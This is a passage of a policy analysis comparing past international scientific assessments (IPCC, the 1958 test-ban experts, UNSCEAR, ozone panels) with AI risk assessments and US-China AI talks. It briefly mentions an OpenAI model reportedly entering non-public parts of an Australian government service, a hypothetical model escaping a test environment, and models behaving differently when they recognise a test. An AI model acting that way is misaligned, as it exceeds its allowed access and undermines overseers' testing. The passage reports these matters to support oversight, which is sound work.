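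The delegates could not agree on how to group countries, so they deleted the figures, although they did not dispute the emissions data. They also cut much of the summary's text on international cooperation, and Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter on that subject, complained publicly. The full report kept the deleted material, but a minister who read only the summary would not have known it existed.

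#### "Welcome" or "note" in 2018

In 2018, governments argued over a report they had already approved. The IPCC published its special report on global warming of 1.5°C that October. The United States joined the consensus on the summary but stated that this did not mean endorsing the findings. At the UN climate conference in Katowice that December, most countries wanted to "welcome" the report, but the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would only "note" it. The conference failed to agree on either word, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026), which reports on UN talks. The final decision instead welcomed the report's "timely completion".

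The missing endorsement did little visible harm to the report's use. Within days of publication, the British government had asked its climate advisers to reconsider the country's emissions target in light of the report, and in June 2019 it put a net-zero target into law.

#### The timetable of the seventh assessment

The current dispute is doing more damage. In the six earlier assessment cycles, governments took between seven months and almost two years to agree on when the main reports would appear, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the standoff. The seventh began in July 2023 and still has no timetable, after governments failed to agree on one at six plenary meetings in a row.

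Countries disagree over whether all three main IPCC reports should be ready for the next "global stocktake", a review of progress that the Paris Agreement requires every five years. It ends in late 2028. Dozens of countries want all three reports by then. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia want the reports on climate impacts and on cutting emissions to come out afterwards, arguing that developing countries need more time to publish research and review drafts. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) reports that India spoke in October 2026 of "profound concerns over the meaningful participation" of those countries' scientists. Saudi Arabia rejected a plan driven by "the political priorities of a select group".

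Kari de Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, sees both obstruction and legitimate concerns about inclusion, and there is evidence for each. More than 30 African countries warned about unreliable electricity and internet connections before the IPCC met online in December 2026, and a negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten managed to take part. But a later date would also keep the report on cutting emissions out of the stocktake. The previous edition of that report found that many cuts were fairly cheap, which is inconvenient for a government that wants to cut emissions slowly.

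China hedged in the dispute over the IPCC's report timeline: it helped the assessment proceed without accepting the deadline it opposed. *IPCC report timeline still undecided after 'most difficult' meeting in China* (Keating, McSweeney and Tandon, 2025) describes China, which hosted the February 2025 plenary in Hangzhou, as one of the countries pushing for a longer deadline. China then brokered the interim deal that let work start that year, according to a Climate Home story carried by PINA, a Pacific news agency.

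By October 2026, the dispute had spread to the budget. At the meeting in Addis Ababa, some countries rejected budget proposals because they seemed to favour a particular timetable, and the talks ended in what Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) calls a "serious funding crisis". Fabrice Lambert, a Chilean delegate, wrote that "the danger was real". The IPCC decides by consensus, and its secretariat can't spend even the money it already has without an agreed budget.

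In early December, governments agreed on a partial budget for 2027, which the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, called a "severe compromise", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). They deferred talks on the timetable again, to a meeting in Singapore in March. The IPCC announced that work on all its planned reports could continue. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the group on climate science, told Le Figaro this was true "but under very difficult conditions".

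#### The American exit

The United States missed an IPCC plenary for the first time in February 2025, after the Trump administration barred its officials from attending the meeting in Hangzhou. NASA also ended its contract for the office supporting the report on cutting emissions, and abolished the post of chief scientist, held by Kate Calvin, co-chair of the group responsible for that report. The United States lost influence by missing this meeting, because the governments there agreed on the outlines of all three main reports (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025*). The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump Blocked Federal Scientists from Attending Latest IPCC Meeting* suggested that the absence might help the IPCC, given the president's hostility to climate science, but added that American negotiators had historically been useful.

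On 7 January 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to withdraw from 66 international bodies, including the IPCC and the UN climate treaty. The text, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), tells agencies to take "immediate steps". The only reason it gives for the whole list is that membership is contrary to American interests, and it disputes no scientific finding. It defines withdrawal from UN bodies as ending participation and funding as far as the law permits, but it lists the IPCC as a non-UN organisation, although two UN agencies created it.

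That classification probably makes little practical difference. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the withdrawal explains that the IPCC has no procedure for leaving, so a country quits by ceasing to attend, nominate authors and pay. The United States had been doing that for almost a year. A later president could apparently reverse the exit from the IPCC by sending a delegation, but lawyers disagree about whether rejoining the climate treaty would need a new Senate vote.

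The eff 

ects on authors have been smaller than one might expect. The US government nominated nobody for the seventh assessment, but scientists found other routes, and Carbon Brief counted 55 authors at American institutions across the three main reports. Governments usually pay for their authors' travel, but in this case American universities formed an alliance to raise the money, and several philanthropies have contributed.

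The loss of funds has been harder to make up. The United States has provided about 30% of all voluntary contributions in the IPCC's history, roughly $67 million, more than four times as much as the EU, the next-largest direct contributor. It gave an average of $1.7 million a year under Biden and nothing in 2025. The Lowy Institute's *An IPCC funding crisis threatens the Asia Pacific* warns that the IPCC could run out of money by 2028. Skea has pointed out that a handful of governments could cover the gap. Other countries did so when Trump cut the contribution in 2017, but nobody has fully replaced it this time. Government contributions had already begun to fall in 2024, so the American decision is not the only cause of the shortfall.

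It's too early to judge the effect on the findings, because governments have not yet approved any of the three main reports. In April 2026, Skea said that the timetable dispute had not delayed the science, and the authors are still drafting. The United States will have no say in the approved wording unless it returns. Bloomberg Government's *Major United Nations Report Faces Budget Woes Amid US Pull Back* (2026) suggested that European countries and China could take larger roles.

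So far, the states that stayed have disrupted the schedule more than the United States did by leaving. Universities and donors could replace some of what it had supplied, but no one could replace the consent of India or Saudi Arabia, because a consensus rule gives every participating government a veto.

### The 1958 Conference of Experts

In March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its nuclear tests and called on the other nuclear powers to stop too. This put the United States under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute. President Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, agreed with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to ask scientists first whether anyone could detect violations of a ban.

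The experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. Americans, Britons, French and Canadians formed a single Western team, while the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania sent separate delegations. *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an article Scoville wrote for the CIA, nevertheless describes the meeting as in effect between the Soviet Union and the West.

#### The system they agreed

The two sides agreed on a worldwide network of 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships. The stations would record sound waves and radio signals, sample the air for radioactive debris and measure ground vibrations. Underground tests were the hardest to catch because they release little or no debris and their vibrations resemble an earthquake's.

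The main way to tell an explosion from an earthquake was the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes outward on all sides, so every station should first record a push. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so a clear initial pull at some stations would identify one. In a weak signal, however, background noise hides the first movement. The experts judged that the network could identify most underground events down to about five kilotons, a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Inspectors could visit the sites of some doubtful events.

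Eisenhower accepted the conclusions. The day after the conference ended, he announced that the United States would suspend its tests for a year once negotiations for a ban began, which they did on 31 October.

#### The new American data

The experts had based their estimates for underground explosions largely on one American test, Rainier, in Nevada in 1957. In October 1958, just before the negotiations opened, the United States exploded several more devices underground in a series called Hardtack II. The new recordings showed that the first movement was harder to read than the experts had thought. An explosion of a given size also produced a weaker signal than expected, so it could be confused with a larger number of small earthquakes.

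According to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, James Fisk, who had led the Western experts in Geneva, told senior officials that the new data were considerably more reliable than the Rainier data. On 5 January 1959, the White House published a statement saying that detection would be more difficult than the conference had concluded four and a half months earlier.

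The Soviet Union refused to reopen the experts' report, which its negotiators regarded as the settled basis for a treaty. A less capable network would also have meant more stations and more foreign inspectors on Soviet territory. The negotiators had reason to be suspicious, since powerful officials in Washington opposed a ban and all the evidence came from American explosions. The Soviet Union did not conduct its own underground nuclear test until 1961, so it had no comparable data to check the American results against.

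Scientists from both sides met again late in 1959 but did not agree on a report. The Americans emphasised the limits of the network, while the Soviet scientists defended the original assessment and criticised the American analysis.

#### What survived

The conference had no permanent body to support it, and nobody built the network. The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty banned explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where detection was less contested, but left underground tests legal. The dispute over seismology was one of several reasons underground tests stayed legal. The two sides also disagreed about how many inspections to allow.

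The American data were real, and the experts had put too much confidence in a single test. But correcting that mistake led to too much pessimism. Later work on seismic monitoring found that the 1958 network would have far exceeded what officials at the time thought a complete ban required. More shared data might have brought both sides closer to that conclusion, but only one side could produce the data.

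### The UN radiation committee

The same nuclear tests led to a much more durable body. In 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and alarm spread well beyond Japan. The following year, the UN General Assembly set up the Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR), with both the United States and the Soviet Union as members.

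Governments first fought over membership of the committee. In the 1955 debate, according to the United Nations record, India argued that countries without a stake in nuclear weapons might be the best qualified to examine the facts. It proposed adding Egypt and Mexico, and both got seats. The members then disagreed over whether the first report should recommend policy. The Soviet Union wanted it to call for an immediate end to nuclear testing, but the majority would not turn a study of radiation into a policy demand. The committee approved the report unanimously in June 1958, less than three weeks before the experts met in Geneva.

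The United Nations Information Service credits the committee's reports with laying the scientific grounds for the 1963 treaty, though it has an interest in praising a UN body. Some historians say governments used the committee to postpone a ban while the experts studied the problem. Both accounts could be true, since the nuclear powers had a reason to keep a committee that gave them time.

UNSCEAR's findings have stayed in use long after that argument ended. The IAEA reported that on the committee's 50th anniversary, the UN Secretary-General credited its reports with prompting large reductions in radiation exposure worldwide. At the time, 21 states appointed its scientists, including the United States, Russia and China. It now has 31 member states, according to the encyclopedia article *United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation*. Trump's withdrawal list includes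 dozens of other UN bodies but not UNSCEAR.

It probably helped that fallout drifted across borders and that any country with an air filter and a laboratory could measure it. This meant no nuclear power could keep the basic evidence to itself. The committee also left exposure limits to other organisations, so a government that disliked a limit could object to them instead.

### The ozone panels

American scientists and agencies led much of the early work on the ozone layer. NASA helped organise a large international assessment in 1985, two years before governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which restricts ozone-depleting chemicals. Since 1989, three panels have advised the protocol's members on the science of ozone depletion, its environmental effects, and the technology and economics of replacing the chemicals. The protocol requires members to review their controls at least every four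 years using the available evidence.

European governments with large chemical industries, notably Britain and France, at first resisted deep cuts in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals depleting the ozone layer. China and India objected to the cost because they wanted cheap refrigerators for their people and richer countries had caused most of the damage. In 1990, members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to create a fund to help developing countries switch to substitutes. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992.

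The ozone panels still report, and governments have used their findings to tighten the treaty several times. Almost every country has ended legal production of CFCs, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. The 2026 withdrawal list does not include the ozone treaties.

Independent measurement has been especially useful when a powerful country was the source of a problem. In 2018, researchers reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, were rising. The following year, scientists used readings from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace a large part of the increase to eastern China. The gas had blown across the sea, so they did not need China's permission to measure it. Chinese authorities tightened enforcement, and emissions fell.

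The assessments deserve only part of the credit for this success. They gave governments good evidence, but those governments also had unusually cheap ways to act on it. A small number of companies made most of the chemicals, and they could develop and sell substitutes. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and the fund paid poorer countries to join.

| Case | What powerful states contested | The body | The findings |
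|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Wording, endorsement, timetable and budget | Still working, with a partial budget for 2027 | Full reports remain in use; dates of the next ones are unsettled |
| Conference of Experts | Whether new American data should change the agreed system | Met once; a follow-up meeting split | The finding on underground tests failed within five months |
| UNSCEAR | Membership, and whether to call for an end to tests | Still working after 71 years | Remain a leading source on radiation |
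| Ozone panels | The need for cuts and who should pay | Still report every four years | Governments tightened controls in response |

### How well do the cases fit AI?

#### Speed

Climate, radiation and ozone scientists can usually spend years on an assessment without its main findings going out of date. People who assess AI are closer to the position of the 1958 experts, who did not have that much time. A stronger AI model may appear between the last draft and publication.

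The 1958 report was harder to revise than the two AI assessments because it was the foundation of a treaty under negotiation. Changing a number in it also changed how many foreign inspectors might enter the Soviet Union. Each edition of the AI assessments is expected to replace the findings of the last, and no treaty depends on them, so a government has less reason to treat a correction as bad faith. That would change if states based a rule on a particular finding, for instance by limiting models that score above a threshold on a shared test. The side that would lose from a new result could then refuse to accept it, as the Soviet negotiators did.

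#### Secrecy

An unreleased AI model is more like an underground explosion than like fallout, because nobody outside the company or government that runs the tests can observe what happens. Suppose the United States announced that classified tests had shown a new model to be far more dangerous than the last Safety Report suggested. Even if the claim were true, it might not persuade Chinese scientists, who could not repeat the tests and might suspect that Washington wanted to justify tighter controls on chip exports.

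Some AI evidence crosses borders, including openly released models and reports from victims of cyberattacks, and for that evidence the ozone case is the better comparison. It is a much weaker comparison for the newest closed models, which matter most to an assessment of future risk.

#### Private ownership

Private companies did not own the central evidence in any of the four cases. Governments ran the nuclear tests, while universities and public agencies made most of the atmospheric measurements. CFC manufacturers knew a great deal about substitutes, and industry experts have served on the ozone technology panel, but no company could stop scientists from measuring the ozone layer. AI developers, by contrast, can refuse researchers access to their models. They also fund much of the research, which Tony Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes as heavily skewed toward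 commercial uses at the expense of work on social effects.

Private ownership of AI could help an assessment survive a government's withdrawal. American scientists stayed in the IPCC after their government left, but without its funding. AI companies have money and unpublished evidence, and the main American developers kept reviewing the Safety Report after Washington withdrew its backing. However, companies can also leave at any time for commercial reasons unrelated to diplomacy.

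#### Two dominant states

The test ban talks are the closest match to the AI case, because two rivals held nearly all the relevant weapons and each saw the subject as a matter of national survival. But in 1958, both governments had asked for the scientists' answer and agreed to negotiate on the basis of it. Neither Washington nor Beijing has promised to act on an AI finding, so each has less to lose from accepting one and less reason to contribute evidence.

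Climate politics involves more countries than AI politics. The United States and China are the largest emitters, but India, Russia, Saudi Arabia and dozens of small island states also have enough at stake to shape the IPCC's work. If AI development spreads to more countries, disputes over the AI assessments may resemble the IPCC's dispute over its timetable. A third state could then block a result that the two great powers had agreed on, although neither AI assessment gives governments a veto over the text.

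### What four cases cannot show

These four famous cases were chosen as illustrations, two of them because they lasted. Assessments that governments quietly abandoned are harder to find, so they are less likely to be included. The tally of two successes, one failure and one body in trouble therefore can't be used to estimate the odds that the UN Panel or the Safety Report will last.

Assessment bodies have lasted both by keeping away from policy, as UNSCEAR does, and by advising on it. The ozone panels have lasted for decades while advising governments directly on which chemicals they can replace. The IPCC is in serious difficulty even though it, like UNSCEAR, is supposed to be neutral on policy. Its troubles don't show that government approval ruins an assessment, since UNSCEAR's national delegations also approve its reports, and the IPCC itself produced six full assessments under its approval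 rules before the present deadlock.

Even the failure in 1958 has several possible causes. The Americans controlled the new evidence, the experts had relied on too little data, the military stakes were very high, and no standing body existed to work through the disagreement. Nobody can tell from a single case which of these was decisive. A permanent panel might have incorporated the Hardtack results, or it might have split along national lines as the scientists did in 1959.

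A single case can still disprove a claim that something can't happen. The IPCC has kept drafting for almost two years without the American government, so a great power's departure does not automatically stop an assessment. Rivals at the Conference of Experts reached a unanimous conclusion, but their agreement broke down before the following spring, so a finding may not last even when both governments have accepted it.

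## Can talks between Washington and Beijing support a shared assessment?

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in May 2024. In September 2026, they agreed to hold further exchanges and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Such talks could supply the international assessments with evidence and make it politically safer for experts to take part. But the two governments have put very little in writing, and they disagree about some of what they said.

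### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to the first talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, and the talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The two delegations came with different aims, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. China's foreign ministry led the Chinese delegation and saw the dialogue partly as a way to steady the wider relationship. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation and treated AI mainly as a question of security and technology governance.

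Both governments called the discussion constructive, but the Americans raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese complained about American restrictions, SecurityWeek reported. China also argued at the meeting for the UN as the "main channel" for governing AI, according to China's State Council. The talks produced no decisions or joint statement, China-US Focus noted, and Geopolitechs saw "very limited consensus" in the Chinese account.

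Biden and Xi reached a narrow understanding on AI when they met in Lima in November 2024. According to the White House's written account, they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They could agree on this policy without accepting any finding about how AI systems behave, and the understanding gave neither country a way to check what the other was doing.

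Officials did not hold another dialogue for 28 months. In Beijing in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at the time that the two countries would set up a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, Brookings reports. On 20 September, Bessent met Chinese officials in New York and proposed a system for the two governments to alert each other to AI incidents. The negotiators kept chip export controls out of the talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's commerce ministry described the exchange as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xi visited Washington later that week, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue and an incident channel.

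Washington and Beijing planned the next exchange for November. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that they had still not announced a date. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen two days later, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count it as the November exchange. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session. The publicly known results are a few remarks by the leaders and Bessent, and include no test results or definition of an incident.

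### Two accounts of the same meetings

After the September visit, each government published a list of results, the White House in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The passages on AI are nearly identical, so officials probably negotiated them together, but the bolder claims come from only one side.

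| Point | American account | Chinese account | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| September: name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" | Written by both |
| September: purpose | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | The same, with "AI" for "SI" | Written by both |
| September: next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" | Written by both |
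| September: alerts | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The same, with "AI" for "SI" | Written by both |
| September: terminology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Not in the list of results | Written by the United States only |
| September: misuse | Not in the passage on the dialogue | The two sides can "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" | China's written account of Xi's remarks |
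| September: Trump's position | "I want to leave it exactly where it is" | The two countries should "strengthen cooperation on AI" | Trump's own post; China's written account of Trump's remarks |
| November: human control | No known written account | AI should always remain "under human control" | China's written account of Xi's remarks |
| November: military use | Humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" | Not in Xinhua's account | Bessent's television interview |
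| November: guardrails | The leaders agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed | Not in Xinhua's account | Trump's remarks |

Washington and Beijing disagree over what to call the technology, and the difference could cause trouble. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that both leaders had adopted Trump's term, "super intelligence", but China's list uses "AI" throughout. Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) shows that in November Xinhua used "super intelligence" only when reporting what Trump said. The Trump administration uses the term for all AI, while researchers usually mean a hypothetical system far more capable than people. An official who received a report of an "SI incident" would need to know which meaning the sender intended.

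China's claim about preventing AI misuse became stronger within days. Its account of the talks on 24 September says Xi suggested that the two sides "can" prevent misuse together. Foreign Minister Wang Yi then said that the two leaders had agreed to this (Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026)). The Chinese account also quotes Trump as saying that AI "concerns the future of humanity", hours after he had posted that he wanted to leave AI where it was and that China agreed. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) presents the post alongside the Chinese text and adds that the White House had published no account of its own by the next morning. Trump may have said both, since a president can oppose new rules and still favour talks.

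*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) points out that Xi's phrase about human control resembles what Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council the day before the September talks. The resemblance is poor evidence that the UN Scientific Panel influenced Xi, because a Chinese government body had used similar language in 2021.

The most important claim from Shenzhen has the weakest documentation. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. He first applied this to "any" decision that AI makes, but later in the interview said only that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The second version would apparently allow a system to choose targets by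 itself once a person had started the operation. Voice of America found no mention of the agreement in the written statements released after the talks. A week later, neither government had explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Trump's "joint guardrails", reported by the columnist Catherine Thorbecke, are equally vague. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds only that Trump did not define superintelligence.

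In the written passages, the two countries commit to exchanging views on the risks of AI, but they do not name any of those risks. A scientific panel could not cite the passages as evidence that Washington and Beijing agree on, for example, how likely AI is to help someone build a biological weapon.

### How the talks could help

Agreed terms would make evidence from the two countries easier to combine. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, suggests organising the dialogue around the risk categories in the International AI Safety Report. American officials would then use the report's vocabulary without having to endorse the report. But the centre narrows "malicious use" to misuse by non-state actors, while the report's category can include attacks by state-linked groups. The narrower definition makes agreement easier because neither government has to discuss its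 own conduct, but any evidence the dialogue produced would not cover those attacks.

The incident channel could supply data that the assessments lack. If a Chinese model broke out of a test environment and Beijing alerted Washington, the governments could later publish the date, the kind of system and the general cause. The UN Panel could then add the case to those that companies have disclosed. Neither written text promises publication. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it is also unclear which incidents would trigger an alert or what information each side would send.

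According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one country could mistake the other's technical failure for an attack. The criteria would therefore be useful in a crisis even if nobody published the alerts. Published alerts would give an assessment only a minimum count of failures, because both governments would have strong reasons to hide failures in military systems. China's September list mentions a planned agreement between the two armed forces on crisis communication, but doesn't connect it with AI.

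Official talks also give experts political cover. At a Brookings event in October, Kyle Chan, a fellow there, said it mattered to have a "green light from the top in China" (China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026)). A Chinese scientist who comments on a draft of the Safety Report is less exposed to accusations of helping a rival when Xi has called for talks on the same dangers. An American official who wants to compare test methods with a Chinese institute can point to an agreement Trump made. Political cover would not remove legal obstacles such as American restrictions on technology transfer, and if a leader withdrew approval, the scientist and the official would be more exposed than before.

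### How the talks could displace the assessments

The governments may keep what they learn to themselves. In November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). If they did this in confidence, each could learn things that no published report contains, and would then have less reason to nominate advisers to the Safety Report or give evidence to the UN Panel, both of which everyone else would still depend on.

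Other countries would also be outside the alert system. During an internal exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. Information Age reports that the Australian government did not learn of this until September. It would not have learned any sooner through a channel between Washington and Beijing. A global alert system would cover such cases. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed one at the Security Council in September, but only as a step to take after countries had made some small agreements and built ways to verify them.

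China says its position has not changed. When a reporter asked whether the dialogue marked a shift towards the American approach, a foreign ministry spokesperson replied that the UN should remain the "main channel" and called the bilateral talks an "important pathway" (Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026)). The Chinese news outlet Jiemian reported that another spokesperson objected to closed and exclusive circles in AI three days before the Shenzhen meeting, after the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration. That objection could also apply to a dialogue between two countries.

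The talks also depend heavily on Trump and Xi. Bessent has said that their relationship now defines relations between the two countries, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). The two leaders planned to meet four times in 2026, the last time in Miami in December, so they have frequent chances to settle problems. But the Geneva dialogue also began with an agreement between two presidents, and it never had a second session under Biden. Placing the new AI talks under the trade consultations also means that a tariff dispute could interrupt them.

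Talks between Washington and Beijing have already survived some strain. The Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, and the leaders still discussed AI three days later. That is encouraging, but discussing AI at a summit is much easier than sharing test results. Analysts told ABC News that economic and military competition makes substantial cooperation unlikely soon (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

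There is little sign yet that the talks are displacing international assessments. Washington decided against both assessments seven months before the new dialogue began, so the dialogue did not cause those decisions. The dialogue also contains too little information to replace a published assessment. The risk of displacement would grow if the talks succeeded and the governments kept the results secret.

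### Which first steps would produce usable evidence?

Unofficial (Track II) dialogues have often been more specific than official ones. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety and proposed several red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Bengio and Andrew Yao took part, and both have worked on the Safety Report. Scientists can therefore bring what they discuss into an assessment without going through either government.

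Other groups work closer to policy. In a joint text from October 2025, participants in a dialogue on the digital economy recognised that AI poses systemic risks that no country can address alone (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2026). The think tank Brookings and Tsinghua University have a long-running dialogue on AI and national security. Brookings (2026) attributes the dialogue's survival to mutual interest rather than trust, and says it lets people explore problems before governments have settled their positions. Brookings is judging its own project, but the dialogue continued through periods when official relations were poor.

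In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Sarah Godek and Karson Elmgren recommend a standing body for the official talks that draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. They argue that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides gain something. But China suspended the maritime talks in 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and did not return until 2024. A standing body would help the talks last, but it would give others evidence only if its members agreed to publish some.

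Chan would start with "selective sharing", in which the two sides discuss a few incidents, including some that are already public. This would reveal little at first, but it could lead them to describe incidents in the same way, and they could later publish yearly totals in that format.

A Tsinghua scholar quoted in Concordia AI's newsletter also favours narrow steps and considers a sweeping framework unrealistic. She suggests talks on terminology, technical exchanges on safety evaluation, and joint or parallel crisis exercises for officials. The exercises would help the officials involved but add little to an assessment, because they mostly show how governments respond, and governments would probably keep the results private.

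James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China and now works at the Center for European Policy Analysis, rejects arms control as a model for now. Lewis argues that the two countries perceive the risks differently and lack the data needed to negotiate limits. Lewis would prefer that they discuss standards and guidelines. A shared assessment could provide some of the missing data, so Lewis's objection is also a reason to support the scientific work first.

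Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment has made the proposal most likely to produce such data. He wants technical exchanges on how to evaluate loss-of-control risks, how to test models that may behave differently when they recognise a test, and how to build test environments that models cannot escape. The two sides could share these methods without giving each other access to secret models or agreeing to limit their own development.

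An American and a Chinese institute could start with a model that anyone can download, run the same loss-of-control test on it separately, and publish their methods and results. If the results differed, the model could not be the reason, so the researchers would look for a fault in the test or in how one institute had run it. Institutes in other countries could repeat the work, and the Safety Report could cite it whether or not either government endorsed the report's next edition.

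## Which designs could survive a great power's withdrawal?

A tariff dispute could interrupt the talks between Washington and Beijing, so the sponsors of the AI assessments also have to plan for losing a great power's cooperation. A government could leave and take its money and nominees. It could stay and obstruct the work, as some governments have done in the IPCC. Or it could withhold new evidence, whether or not it still attends. Most designs protect against only one or two of these three problems.

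### Expert control of the text

Both AI assessments already leave the wording to experts, so nobody has to renegotiate the text when a state leaves. But governments have little stake in a text they never agreed to, and a government that objects can still challenge the mandate or the budget.

While governments were negotiating the UN Panel's terms, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggested a compromise in which a council of 40 member states would review each annual report. Any state could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the experts' wording would take a two-thirds majority. If all 40 voted, a great power would need 26 other states to reach the required 27 votes. A large bloc might have enough votes on its own. The Group of 77 includes 134 of the UN's 193 members, so it would hold about 28 seats if the council had the same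 proportions.

The council would also approve the finished report, by a two-thirds vote if it could not reach consensus. Fourteen states could therefore hold up publication. Morse and colleagues thought some political influence was worth accepting because governments would publicise and use a report they had backed. The final UN resolution included no such council.

Another option is to leave governments out. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, establish what scientists agree on. Governments could not withdraw from such a process or obstruct it from inside, but they would have no duty to consider its findings.

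### Two parallel assessments

In August 2024, shortly before governments committed to creating a UN panel, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) argued that no single body could do the whole job. The paper, which drew on a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, argued that a body that includes every country is slow, and that one that relies on peer-reviewed research misses companies' latest data. It proposed that the UN produce a broad report every few years, with governments closely involved as in the IPCC. Independent scientists, hosted by another organisation, would publish a narrower report on advanced AI at least once a year.

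A state that stalled one of these reports could not stop the other. But producing two reports requires a second secretariat and places more demands on a limited number of experts. Pouget and colleagues also warned against tying the reports too closely together. If the scientists had to wait for the UN before publishing, a dispute among governments would delay both reports.

Governments instead ended up with a UN Panel report that is broad but also annual and controlled by experts. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a scientist-led UN report might dilute the content on AI risks without gaining the legitimacy of involving governments. The Panel's brief on loss of control suggests that this dilution has not happened. The concern about legitimacy still applies, because neither assessment requires officials from rival states to work through the evidence together.

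The Safety Report also still lacks the permanent host that Pouget and colleagues recommended. They considered three candidates:

- The network of AI safety institutes is close to the people who test models, but it has few members and China is not among them.
- The OECD has long experience with annual reports. It generally needs consensus among its 38 mostly wealthy members, which include the United States.
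- The International Science Council, a nongovernmental body that coordinates scientific organisations, scored best on independence and inclusiveness. However, it often depends on funding for single projects and might have less weight with AI companies.

The science council looks like the safest of these designs if the main worry is an American withdrawal, because no government can veto its work. It would need advance funding to take on the report.

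### Pooled funding for several years

The UN Panel's first report depended on three governments and one private donor. In a pooled fund, many donors would pay for several years at once, and none could reserve its money for favoured topics. Suppose the fund collected five years' money in advance and took no more than 15% of it from any donor. If a donor left in the second year, the current five-year budget would be safe, and the others would have three years to replace at most 15% of the next one. Pledges would give less protection, because a new government can cancel them.

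Donors would lose some influence under this arrangement, and many would find it hard to pay so far ahead. Outsiders could check the 15% limit only if the Panel published the size of each contribution. Tucker and colleagues criticised it for not doing so. The Panel would also need authority to spend the money without a new vote every year, to avoid budget deadlocks like the IPCC's.

### Published rules for dissent

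Britain asked the Panel to publish rules for handling disagreement. Participants at a February 2026 meeting also wanted clear rules on authorship, review and who makes decisions, according to the *Summary Multilateral AI Diplomacy Feb 5* (2026).

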